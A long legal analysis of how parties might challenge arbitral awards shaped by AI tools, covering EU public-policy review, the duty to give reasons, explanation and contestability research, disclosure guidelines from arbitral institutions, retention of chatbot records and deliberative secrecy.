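*Royal Football Club Seraing* helps the losing party a little more. The Belgian club had challenged FIFA's ban on outside investors owning a share in players' transfer value. It lost before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the Swiss Federal Tribunal upheld the award, and the Brussels Court of Appeal treated the matter as closed. In August 2025 the Court of Justice held that a court in an EU member state must be able to review such an award for consistency with EU public policy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Final whistle* notes that this review is not limited to competition law, and Mondaq's *RFC Seraing v FIFA* gives free movement as another example. According to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice confirms EU courts must be able to review*, the Advocate General had proposed review against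 all EU law, but the Court did not go that far. A party must therefore show that the rule it relies on is fundamental, and citing an EU regulation would not be enough to show this.

The most promising link is the right to effective judicial protection in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the draft guidelines connect the high-risk category to that article. But in *Royal Football Club Seraing* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union took that right to mean that a court must be able to review the award, whatever rules governed the arbitrators. As applied there, the right did not prescribe how arbitrators should work.

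A missing technical file at a software company is unlikely to be enough to annul an award. A failure of human oversight is more likely to be enough, particularly if nobody checked the system's decision before it became the award. In that case the party's underlying argument is that no person decided, and the breach of the Act helps support it.

### Agreeing to a machine's decision

Parties who agree to AI decision-making give up much of their right to complain that an AI system made the decision. They cannot give up the right to object on public policy grounds in the same way, because public policy protects the legal system as well as the parties. Benetton had never mentioned competition law to the arbitrators, but the Court of Justice still treated the point as one of public policy.

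Consent can, however, prevent a procedure from offending public policy. The Court in *Seraing* repeated the European Court of Human Rights' rule that parties to voluntary arbitration may waive some procedural rights, provided the waiver is free, lawful and unequivocal. Two companies may well satisfy that test if they negotiate a clause that lets software decide a small pricing dispute, with a person available to correct errors. A clause that only allows the arbitrator to use "appropriate technology" would not clearly permit a machine to decide.

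FIFA's rules, by contrast, had imposed arbitration on Seraing, and the Court did not treat the club as having freely given up judicial protection. An employee who must accept an AI decision-maker to get a job has a similar argument, at least for rights that EU law guarantees.

The parties' agreement also cannot cover what they did not foresee. A company that accepts a machine's judgment has not accepted forged evidence or an order to carry out a cartel, and the AI Act's duties would bind the provider and the arbitrator regardless of the contract. But a company that freely chose the software, took part without complaint and then lost will have trouble persuading a court that decisions by machines are fundamentally intolerable.

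## What an explanation must contain

A party that suspects AI shaped its award will probably start by asking for an explanation. An arbitrator could answer truthfully in very different ways. Suppose the turbine buyer loses because it complained too late, and asks why.

The arbitrator can give *legal reasons*, which justify the result. For example, the contract required notice within 30 days and the buyer took 48, so the claim fails. A *causal account* describes how the result came about. Perhaps the arbitrator doubted that the deadline was strict, read a chatbot's draft that treated it as strict, and stopped doubting. A *statement of AI use* lists what the system did, such as summarizing both briefs and drafting half the award.

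An arbitrator's legal reasons could read the same whether or not the arbitrator used a chatbot. A statement that the arbitrator used AI doesn't show whether the AI's draft changed the arbitrator's mind. Arbitration laws usually require only the legal reasons, but most complaints about AI depend on a causal account of how the arbitrator reached the decision.

### What reasons are for

In *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), a woman with Canadian-born children faced deportation and asked for an exemption on humanitarian grounds. Officials refused without a hearing or formal reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada, in a passage that the Quebec Superior Court quotes, listed the benefits of written reasons. Writing them makes the decision-maker set out the issues and the reasoning, which can improve the decision. Reasons also show the parties that someone considered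 the relevant points, and help them appeal or otherwise challenge the decision. People who receive reasons are more likely to feel that they were treated fairly.

Quebec's Court of Appeal applied similar thinking to arbitration in *Smart Systems* (2008). It upheld the annulment of an award that lacked reasons, because parties who agree on a reasoned award are entitled to one. The court warned that parties would abandon arbitration if courts overlooked such breaches. The same judgment contains Sheehan's remark that people often discover a mistake when they try to justify a first impression.

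Machine-written reasons can be clear, cover every issue and give the losing party something to challenge. But an arbitrator who does not write the reasons, or at least work through them closely, never tests their first impression of the case.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) reports that research on procedural justice finds people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them intelligibly. A courteous, well-organized draft may therefore lead a losing party to feel fairly treated and not challenge the decision, even if the draft doesn't reflect how the arbitrator decided.

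Sheehan also quotes the legal scholar Richard Re, who thinks it matters that the deciding court itself has justified its decision, and that a good justification from somebody else is not enough. The arbitrator can presumably adopt another's text, as Reynolds did in South Africa after revising his assistant's draft, but must at least read it and agree with it.

### Reasons written to order

Suppose an arbitrator asks a chatbot to draft an award dismissing a buyer's claim against a supplier. The draft cites the contract's notice clause, with a count of the days and reasons for rejecting the buyer's excuses. The arbitrator then asks for an award in the buyer's favor from the same file, and the new draft is just as fluent, but its reasons are that the supplier knew about the delay and had promised to pay for it. Either draft might satisfy the duty to give reasons, even though it omits the arbitrator's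 instruction, which is the main cause of its conclusion.

A draft's stated reasons can also omit something that influenced it when nobody tells the tool who should win. If the arbitrator's question refers to "the buyer's late complaint", that wording may tip the answer toward the supplier. The draft will discuss the contract but may not mention the wording of the question. Asking the chatbot afterwards why it favored the supplier only produces another explanation, which may also leave out the wording.

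Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this reasoning can influence the answer, it is better evidence than a justification written afterwards, but it may be incomplete. A more reliable test is to remove the loaded phrase from the question, ask it again several times and see whether the answers change. This would show whether the phrase influenced the draft, but the party would still need to find out what influenced the arbitrator.

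### Human judges also rationalize

One could reply that judges, too, may decide on instinct and then look for a rule that fits. The remark in *Smart Systems* assumes that judges begin with first impressions. If the law accepts human reasons without asking what caused the decision, it seems unfair to ask more when a machine has helped. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, acknowledge a similar worry about double standards, since transparency rules for algorithms can demand more than institutions normally provide.

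The reply is a sound objection to demanding a complete causal account, because no arbitrator could honestly give one, and a court would be right not to ask for it. But the parties accepted the arbitrator's instincts when they chose the arbitrator, and they did not choose the chatbot. In *Fleetwood*, the English court needed to know that Moore had written to the Football Association and received an answer, not every thought that led to his decision. Whether an outside source contributed to an award is a much narrower question than why a person found an argument convincing, and it often has a factual answer.

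A judge who can't find a respectable argument for a first impression may change the decision, but a chatbot asked for support may invent some, as happened in Quebec.

A losing party should therefore ask only what the tool produced, what the arbitrator read before deciding, and whether any of it became a ground of the decision.

### When a decision is wrong by its maker's own standard

An explanation might also help by showing that the decision was mistaken. Most of the technical work on this concerns automated decisions such as those about loans and jobs. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two aims for such explanations. In *recourse*, a rejected applicant accepts that the decision was right and asks what to change, such as paying off a debt before applying again. In *contestability*, the applicant believes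 the decision was wrong and wants evidence to overturn it. Recourse is of little use to the turbine buyer, because the buyer cannot go back and complain sooner about the same turbines.

Freiesleben and colleagues then define when a decision is wrong. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant will repay and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision equals *y*, so the bank lends exactly when the applicant will repay. "Normative" refers to the bank's own principles, whether or not they are good.

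The bank cannot see the future, so it works from data *x*, such as income and debts. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a person with those data will repay. The bank also chooses a threshold τ, which reflects how much risk of error it accepts. The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the one the data warrant, is:

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

In practice the bank does not know *p* and may have the wrong *x*. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data on file, *x̃*. Its actual decision is:

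*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

An applicant can contest the decision on normative grounds if it differs from *y*, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from *d*(*x*). Sometimes only one of these grounds applies. If everything in the file points to default but the applicant later wins the lottery and repays, the refusal was normatively wrong, although the bank did what the data warranted.

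### What an error nearby proves

Developers have several standard tools for explaining a model's decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives data similar to the person's that would have led to the opposite decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the model around one person's data with a simple linear formula, which shows what pushed the score up or down. The Anchors method looks for conditions that almost always produce the same decision in similar cases.

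People can check these explanations against common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get, so the model has an error somewhere, but the applicant still does not know whether the refusal was wrong.

They show why with an artificial model. Each applicant is described by one number, *x*, between 0 and 1, which equals the applicant's true probability of repayment. The model's score is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The bank lends if the score is above 0.5.

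| *x* | True probability | Model's score | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

An applicant at 0.20 learns that someone at 0.26 would have got the loan. People so alike should receive the same decision, so the bank must have got one of the two wrong. But the mistake is the loan at 0.26, and the refusal was right. (The paper's own example uses 0.25, which scores exactly 0.5 and so just misses the threshold.)

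LIME proves even less. Around 0.60, it would show that a higher *x* lowers the score, when it should raise it. The model's estimate is wrong (0.80 instead of 0.60), yet every decision within 0.1 of this applicant is correct.

The paper's argument about Anchors is weaker. In the example, the Anchors explanation is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, which conflicts with a correct rule that the bank should refuse anyone below 0.5. The paper then cites an applicant at 0.55, whose loan was properly approved, but the correct rule does not cover that applicant. If a correct rule does cover someone and the decision contradicts it, the rule and the decision are enough to prove the decision wrong without Anchors.

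A party can often show that a decision misapplies a legal rule without analyzing any software. If the contract allows 30 days for complaints and the buyer complained after 21, an award that dismisses the claim as late is wrong. But a court hearing an application to annul the award does not correct such errors.

### Three kinds of evidence that warrant reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a decision-maker's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that the data on file were wrong.

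Suppose a model estimates the probability of repayment as 0.95 minus 0.9 times the share of income that goes to debt payments, and the bank lends if the estimate is above 0.60. An applicant's file shows that she earns 4,000 euros a month and pays 2,000 on debts. Her share is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and the bank refuses. But the file is wrong, because she has paid off her car and now pays 1,200 euros a month. Her correct share is 0.3, which gives an estimate of 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68, so by its own standard the bank should lend.

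Finding an error is not enough unless correcting it would change the decision. If the true payments were 1,800 euros, the corrected score would be 0.545 and the refusal would stand. The proof also assumes that the model is right, but a bank can hardly dispute that while it continues to use the model.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Building a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall. Suppose a bank could have ended up with any of ten such models, and seven would refuse an applicant while three would lend. One group must be wrong, so at least 30 percent of the models get this applicant wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller of the two shares as a lower bound on the chance of an incorrect decision.

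This is weaker evidence than a corrected file. The 30 percent is the chance that a model picked at random from the ten would approve. If the bank's model is one of the seven that refuse, the refusal may still be right. The split mainly shows that the outcome depended partly on luck.

*Overruling evidence* is relevant information that the model did not take into account. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. These could make the accusation unreasonable, even if it was reasonable before anyone saw them.

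The paper offers a proof that, with ideal models, more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with more than a 0.9 chance of repaying, and the initial evidence gives every applicant a 0.92 chance. The bank lends to all of them, and on average 8 percent of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half have a 0.96 chance and half 0.88. The bank now follows its cautious policy more accurately by refusing the second half, but most of them would have repaid, so on average 46 percent of all its decisions are wrong.

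### From a loan to an award

A finding of fact in an arbitration is somewhat like the bank's decision. Under the usual civil standard, the arbitrator accepts a fact if it is more likely than not, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The question of when the turbines arrived also has a true answer. The comparison fits questions of law much less well. Two lawyers can agree on every fact and still disagree about what a notice clause means, and no later event will settle the question the way a repaid loan does.

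An arbitral award can rest on wrong data. For example, turbines arrive on March 30 and the buyer complains 21 days later, on April 20. An AI summary gives the delivery date as March 3, which makes the gap 48 days, and the arbitrator dismisses the claim because the complaint came too late. The buyer can prove the error with one delivery note, and correcting it would reverse the result. But this proof does little to help the buyer get the award annulled, because the mistake is one of fact.

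No one can repeat the arbitrator's decision with the correct date. Even if the buyer gave the corrected file to the same chatbot and got a different draft, the arbitrator might still have dismissed the claim for another reason.

The buyer might try to show predictive multiplicity by submitting the case file to ten chatbots, and get four answers in its favor. This would not meet the paper's definition, because the ten chatbots do not come from the same training process. More basically, ten human arbitrators might also split six to four. In the Quebec case, another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, and that alone was no reason to annul the award. Parties who choose an arbitrator accept that a different one might have ruled the other way. The split is more troubling if the arbitrator signed a chatbot's draft unread, because the buyer then lost on the output of a tool it never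 chose. But the split does not help prove that this happened.

Overruling evidence might be an email in which the supplier promised to pay for the delay. If the buyer filed the email and the AI summary left it out, the buyer can claim that the tribunal failed to consider the buyer's main argument. If the buyer finds the email after the award, it will usually be too late to use it, even if it clearly shows that the result was wrong. An arbitrator who has issued a final award can normally correct only slips such as an arithmetical error, whereas a bank can reopen a loan file at any time.

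The framework relies on a decision-maker who wants to apply its own standards correctly and will consider evidence that it failed. Freiesleben and colleagues leave adversarial settings for future work. In arbitration, the supplier has an award in its favor and a strong reason to defend it, so even conclusive proof of a mistake gives the buyer little to bargain with.

### When the ground itself is forbidden

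Huang and Grote also find serious limits in counterfactual explanations, but they see more use for them, partly because they require less of an explanation. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. A suspicious counterfactual can do that even if it could never justify overturning the decision.

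Another reason is that Huang and Grote include discrimination, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude ethical objections. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The employer would presumably rather tell him about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race, even if experience is the smaller change. He does not need to show that he was the best candidate, because the employer should not have used his race at all.

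Annulment is closer to Kenji's complaint than to the loan applicant's. If the arbitrator who awarded 40,000 euros a day would have awarded less without the chatbot's answer, the arbitrator relied on material outside the record. This helps the supplier even if 40,000 euros was exactly the right amount.

A party cannot count on receiving the counterfactual it needs. A decision-maker that selects which counterfactuals to disclose can pick harmless ones, a practice that Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call "explanation hacking". The number of possible tests also grows quickly when combinations of traits matter. A model might give no advantage to white applicants or to men in general, and still favor white men. Huang and Grote think showing people their own file is better for a simple error in the data. For other cases, they would let people ask the model a limited number of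 their own questions, with help from a trained case worker. In a large commercial arbitration, the parties' lawyers and experts could presumably provide that help.

Huang and Grote's account is hard to apply to arbitration mainly because it assumes a fully automated decision. They set aside cases in which a person has the final say, because that person may misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one. Most uses of AI in arbitration leave the final say to a person. A counterfactual about the chatbot may show what would have changed its draft, but the supplier still needs evidence about what would have changed the award.

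### Explanations that EU law already requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recognized a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

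The explanation in this case was easy to understand but apparently failed to show what caused the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check what it told her.

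The CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Its purpose is to let the person comment on the decision and contest it, so a summary that does not describe the actual procedure would also be inadequate.

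Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold any further information. The GDPR's recitals recognize trade secrets but say they should not lead to a refusal of all information. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarizes the court's solution as in camera proceedings, in which an authority or court examines the disputed material privately. A similar procedure might suit an arbitrator who has good reason to keep some exchanges with a chatbot confidential.

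Few parties to an arbitration could use this right directly. The GDPR protects people, so the turbine buyer, a company, cannot invoke it. An employee or consumer could, but the right to contest covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An award falls outside that category if the arbitrator genuinely reviews the AI draft, though the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly in its earlier *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. The right is also slow to enforce, and a party to an arbitration may have only three months to apply for annulment. CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to have that ruling enforced when the CJEU decided her case in February 2025.

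The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) fits arbitration better on paper because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, even if a human arbitrator is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An arbitrator would thus have to provide something like a statement of AI use and the principal legal reasons.

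It is not entirely clear whether this right already applies. Its original start date was August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 concern sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date did not change. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an arbitrator could plausibly reply that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

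Other problems will remain after that date. A general chatbot may never count as high-risk, and it is uncertain whether a company can be an "affected person". An arbitrator's refusal to answer does not make the award void. If the arbitrator does answer, the party gets the arbitrator's own description of what the tool did. Jeanniot gave such a description voluntarily, but nobody could check it without his prompts and the tool's output.

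## Access to the inputs, outputs and records of the AI system

A party can't ask for an arbitrator's prompts and outputs until it knows that the arbitrator used AI. In Quebec the false citations suggested AI use, but an award without such mistakes may show no sign of it.

### What the guidance asks arbitrators to disclose

Since 2024, several arbitral bodies have published guidance that could make AI use easier to discover. The most detailed is the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) in London. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Sweden has published a *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), and VIAC (2025), the Vienna arbitration center, has issued a short note. Osler, a Canadian law firm, summarizes the guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC), and Clifford Chance's *CIETAC Issues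 APAC's First Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) summarizes those of China's international arbitration commission, CIETAC. Freshfields describes the guidance of the AAA and its international division, the ICDR.

Two institutions have also revised their rules. KCAB International (2026), in South Korea, added a provision on AI, but the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) did not, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* explains.

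| Text | What an arbitrator should tell the parties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciarb guideline | Consult them on any AI tool, and refrain from using it if they disagree | Only if adopted in the case |
| SVAMC guidelines | AI-generated information from outside the record, before relying on it | Only if adopted in the case |
| SCC guide | Any AI use in researching, interpreting or applying facts and law | No, an encouragement |
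| VIAC note | The tool and its tasks, if the arbitrator thinks this necessary | No |
| CIETAC guidelines | Whatever disclosure protocol the parties and tribunal settle on | No, separate from the rules |
| AAA-ICDR guidance | AI use that materially affects the process or the reasoning | No, an encouragement |
| KCAB rules, Article 16.5 | Nothing specific, but the tribunal "is encouraged to discuss" AI tools | The rules bind, but this article only encourages |
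| ICC rules | Nothing about AI | The rules bind |

Most of these texts therefore don't require an arbitrator to say anything about AI. Secondary accounts sometimes make them sound stricter. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* lists the Ciarb guideline as requiring disclosure where AI use may affect the evidence or the outcome, but the guideline's wording is that such disclosure "may be required", and the passage is about AI use by the parties. Some institutions have no text on AI. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* found no official AI code at the London Court of International Arbitration.

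Non-binding guidance becomes binding when the parties agree to it or the tribunal puts it in a procedural order. California's SB 574 also wrote into law a rule nearly the same as SVAMC's on information from outside the record. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee) reports that Oliver Armas of Hogan Lovells told a panel in August 2026 that procedural orders now cover which AI uses are allowed and which must be disclosed. The panelists disagreed on how strict disclosure rules should be. Michele Sonen of Jus Mundi wanted tribunals to disclose AI use but was wary of institutions making this mandatory. Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without telling the parties.

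Ciarb's long-form procedural order would give a losing party the most information. The tribunal must give written notice before any "High Risk AI Use", which includes any use that could introduce a non-human influence on the award. The parties have 14 days to comment, and either may ask for a hearing. The tribunal then has 14 days to issue a written decision, or it must abandon the proposed use. Any participant who makes a high-risk use must also identify the parts of a document that a generative tool drafted. The order seems to count the tribunal as a participant, so an arbitrator bound by it might have to mark the AI-drafted parts of the award.

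The Kluwer post on the ICC rules proposes a simpler test based on the ICC's treatment of tribunal secretaries. A tribunal would not have to disclose using AI for search, transcription or translation. It would have to disclose using AI for summaries, chronologies and legal memoranda, because their content can end up in the award. It could not use AI to weigh evidence or produce the award's reasoning, even with the parties' consent. The test is easy to apply, but it exempts search, and a search tool can return the ruling on notice periods that defeats the turbine buyer's claim. The buyer would then have to rely on its right to be heard.

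India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations on AI use in courts on June 3, 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls them the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited AI use. They would not bind arbitrators, and the post advises against copying them wholesale in arbitration, where the tribunal, counsel and the institution use AI separately and owe different duties. The disclosure rule it singles out covers AI-generated evidence submitted to a court, so it would not inform litigants about a judge's use of AI.

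### Which records a challenge could need

A disclosure that follows this guidance may name only a tool and a task, such as "legal research". The party then knows what to ask for next.

| Record | What it could show | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded documents | Whether the tool had the whole file or only one side's brief | Arbitrator, vendor |
| Prompts | Whether the arbitrator asked for a decision or only for sources | Arbitrator, vendor |
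| Outputs | Facts, authorities and reasons that the tool supplied | Arbitrator, vendor |
| Drafts of the award | What the arbitrator had written before and after using the tool | Arbitrator, any co-arbitrators or secretary |
| Tool, version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system | Vendor; the arbitrator may know only the product's name |
| Verification notes | Whether anyone checked the output | Arbitrator, if there are any |

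Drafts may be the most useful of these records, and obtaining them doesn't require an AI company's involvement. If a draft dated before the chatbot session already dismisses the buyer's claim because notice was late, the arbitrator has a good answer to the charge of delegating the decision to the chatbot. Jeanniot's defense is that he had such a draft.

The records can disappear quickly. An arbitrator may delete a chat the same day, and OpenAI has normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within about 30 days. Some business customers arrange for the vendor to keep nothing. A court can stop the deletion, as a federal magistrate judge in New York did in 2025 when publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted its chat logs as evidence. But OpenAI was the defendant in that case, whereas the company behind an arbitrator's chatbot is not a party to the dispute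 and may be in another country.

Arbitrators also have reasons both to keep records of their AI use and to delete them. Mayer Brown advises them to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. But every body in the table that has issued AI guidance raises concerns about confidentiality, and the safest way to protect a client's secrets on a vendor's server is to erase them. An arbitrator who deletes everything when the case closes may only be following good data practice, so a court will find it hard to infer anything from missing records unless a procedural order required the arbitrator to keep them.

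### Why running the prompt again is a poor substitute

If the output is gone but the prompt survives, a party might enter the prompt again, but the new answer may differ. A language model builds its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and most chat products then choose partly at random. If the model had a 98 percent chance of making the same choice at each of 200 steps, the chance of getting an identical passage would be 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2 percent. An early difference can also change the conclusion, because each later word depends on the ones before it.

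The system may also have changed since the decision. Vendors replace models and rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt. A tool with web access will find different pages in November than in May. Some products draw on the user's earlier chats, which the losing party does not have. Even with random word selection switched off, small differences in how the servers do the arithmetic can change a word in the output.

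If rerunning a prompt produces an answer that differs from the award, that does not show that the arbitrator wrote the award alone. Ciarb's template agreement nonetheless lets a tribunal require a party to disclose its prompts so that the tribunal can recreate the output. Freshfields report that SVAMC likewise advises disclosing the tool's name, its settings and the prompts. A saved copy of the output would be better evidence and easier to provide. The Ciarb clause also gives the parties no matching right to the tribunal's prompts.

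### Secrecy of deliberations

An arbitrator who has kept the AI system's inputs, outputs and records may still refuse to disclose them, citing deliberative secrecy. This principle keeps confidential how judges and arbitrators reached their decision, so that they can speak frankly, change their minds and avoid pressure from the parties.

The leading Canadian case on the limits of deliberative secrecy is *Tremblay v. Quebec (Commission des affaires sociales)*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1992. Noémie Tremblay, a welfare recipient, wanted the government to pay for her dressings and bandages. Two members of a social affairs commission heard her appeal and drafted a decision in her favor. The commission's legal counsel usually reviewed drafts, but counsel was away, so the president read this one instead and disagreed with it. The question then went to a meeting of the commission's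 members, where a majority also disagreed with the draft, and one of the two who had heard the case changed her mind. The president broke the resulting tie against Tremblay.

Her lawyer wanted to question the commission's secretary about how cases came to these meetings, but the commission claimed deliberative secrecy. The Supreme Court allowed the questions because they concerned the formal process rather than what any member had thought about the case. It added that secrecy remains the rule for administrative tribunals, but a court may lift it when a litigant has valid reasons to believe that the process breached natural justice. The court held that the process had been unfair.

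Under this distinction, a court could ask an arbitrator which tool they used, on what dates and for which tasks. Prompts are more difficult because some reveal the arbitrator's thoughts, which the rule protects. "Find cases on notice clauses" reveals little, but "I think the buyer is lying about the phone call, help me say so politely" should be protected. Outputs deserve less protection than prompts like the second one because they are not the arbitrator's thoughts. An output containing a daily electricity price that neither side proved is not a deliberation, just as the email in which the Football Association's manager answered the arbitrator in *Fleetwood* was not.

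The exception can also be circular, since a party may need the records to find valid reasons for seeing them. Tremblay could give such reasons without the records because the meetings were an institutional practice and the secretary knew about them. Invented citations would probably also be a valid reason, as Administrative Law Matters has argued. A party whose award contains no such mistake has much less evidence to support a request.

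The argument for extending the *Tremblay* exception to arbitrators is fairly strong, at least for questions about process. The Court relaxed the secrecy rule because courts must be able to review whether administrative decisions are fair, and a court that can annul an award for a breach of procedure has the same need. Some doubt remains about whether *Tremblay* applies to arbitration, because the case concerned a public body and Quebec's code expressly binds arbitrators to secrecy.

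### Getting evidence from the arbitrator

English courts have been less receptive. In *P v Q*, a party seeking to remove two arbitrators also asked for the tribunal's communications with its secretary. Popplewell held that such documents must be strictly necessary for a fair decision on the removal application, and refused the request. He already had the arbitrators' statements and recorded hours, and the main sign of a problem was one misdirected email. He left room for very rare exceptions. A party challenging a decision that cites five fictitious authorities could argue that its case is one of them, but it would be unwise to count on success.

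Many US states have adopted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, a model law from 2000. Under its section 14, an arbitrator generally cannot testify, or be required to produce records, about what happened in the arbitration, to the same extent as a judge. This does not apply if a party seeks to vacate the award for fraud, corruption, evident partiality or prejudicial misconduct and first makes out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody answers it. The exception does not cover a claim that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. A party that suspects the arbitrator delegated the decision to AI should therefore also plead misconduct if it can, because only that claim might give it access to the arbitrator's records.

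Federal courts have also been wary of evidence from arbitrators about their reasoning. In *Hoeft v. MVL Group* (2003), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that a judge should not have relied on an arbitrator's deposition about the reasons for an award. It is unclear how federal courts would treat an arbitrator's chatbot records. *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a petition based on an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, might have tested this, but A&O Shearman reports that the court dismissed it on jurisdictional grounds.

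American judges have been more willing to allow access to the parties' own AI records. A&O Shearman cites a New York ruling that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for trial preparation covered documents that a litigant had generated with AI. A California court protected prompts written by lawyers, but only in part, because their side had used the outputs to advance its case. By analogy, an arbitrator who defends an award in the press by describing the role a tool played, as Jeanniot did, has a weaker claim to keep the exchange with the tool secret. The analogy is imperfect, because deliberative secrecy protects the institution as well as the arbitrator, who may not be free to waive it.

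### Vendors' secrets and public decisions

The software vendor may also object, but its objection should matter less in arbitration than elsewhere, because the turbine buyer wants the arbitrator's prompts and the system's responses, which don't reveal how the model works. For information that a vendor does need to protect, the Court of Justice's solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was to let a court or authority examine it privately.

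The Houston school district used a private company's formula to score teachers by their students' test results and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its equations and source code secret as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having more access to the code than any teacher would get. Correcting one teacher's score could have changed everyone else's, because the whole district's results had to be run again. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the parties settled later that year. The judge did not order the company to publish its code. He reasoned that if a secret formula prevents a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while keeping the formula secret.

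The case is not a direct precedent, because an arbitrator does not owe the parties due process under the US Constitution. But a court could still follow its remedy by annulling an award because nobody can check a figure that determined it. The court would not have to force the vendor to reveal anything.

Eric Loomis lost his challenge in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had sentenced him to prison after reading a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer would not reveal how the program weighed its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on the access Loomis did have, since he could check his questionnaire answers and public criminal record for mistakes. It also noted that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it anyway. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) instead presents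 the case as one Loomis lost for lack of access. For future cases, the court required warnings about the program's limits.

Access to the inputs would help a party to an arbitration more than it helped Loomis. If the arbitrator uploaded only the supplier's brief, for example, the list of uploaded files is enough to show a serious error.

In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), the dispute was about disclosing whether AI was used at all. Thomas Elsbury had made a freedom of information request to the British tax authority about its use of AI in reviewing claims for research tax relief. The authority first admitted that it held relevant information but withheld it, then refused to confirm or deny that it held any. A tribunal ordered it to confirm or deny, and took seriously the damage that such secrecy could do to taxpayers' trust.

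Freedom of information law does not apply to private arbitrators, but the reasoning still supports a modest request for confirmation that an AI tool helped to prepare an award. That confirmation would reveal almost nothing about the deliberations, so a court could order it even if it protected every prompt from disclosure.

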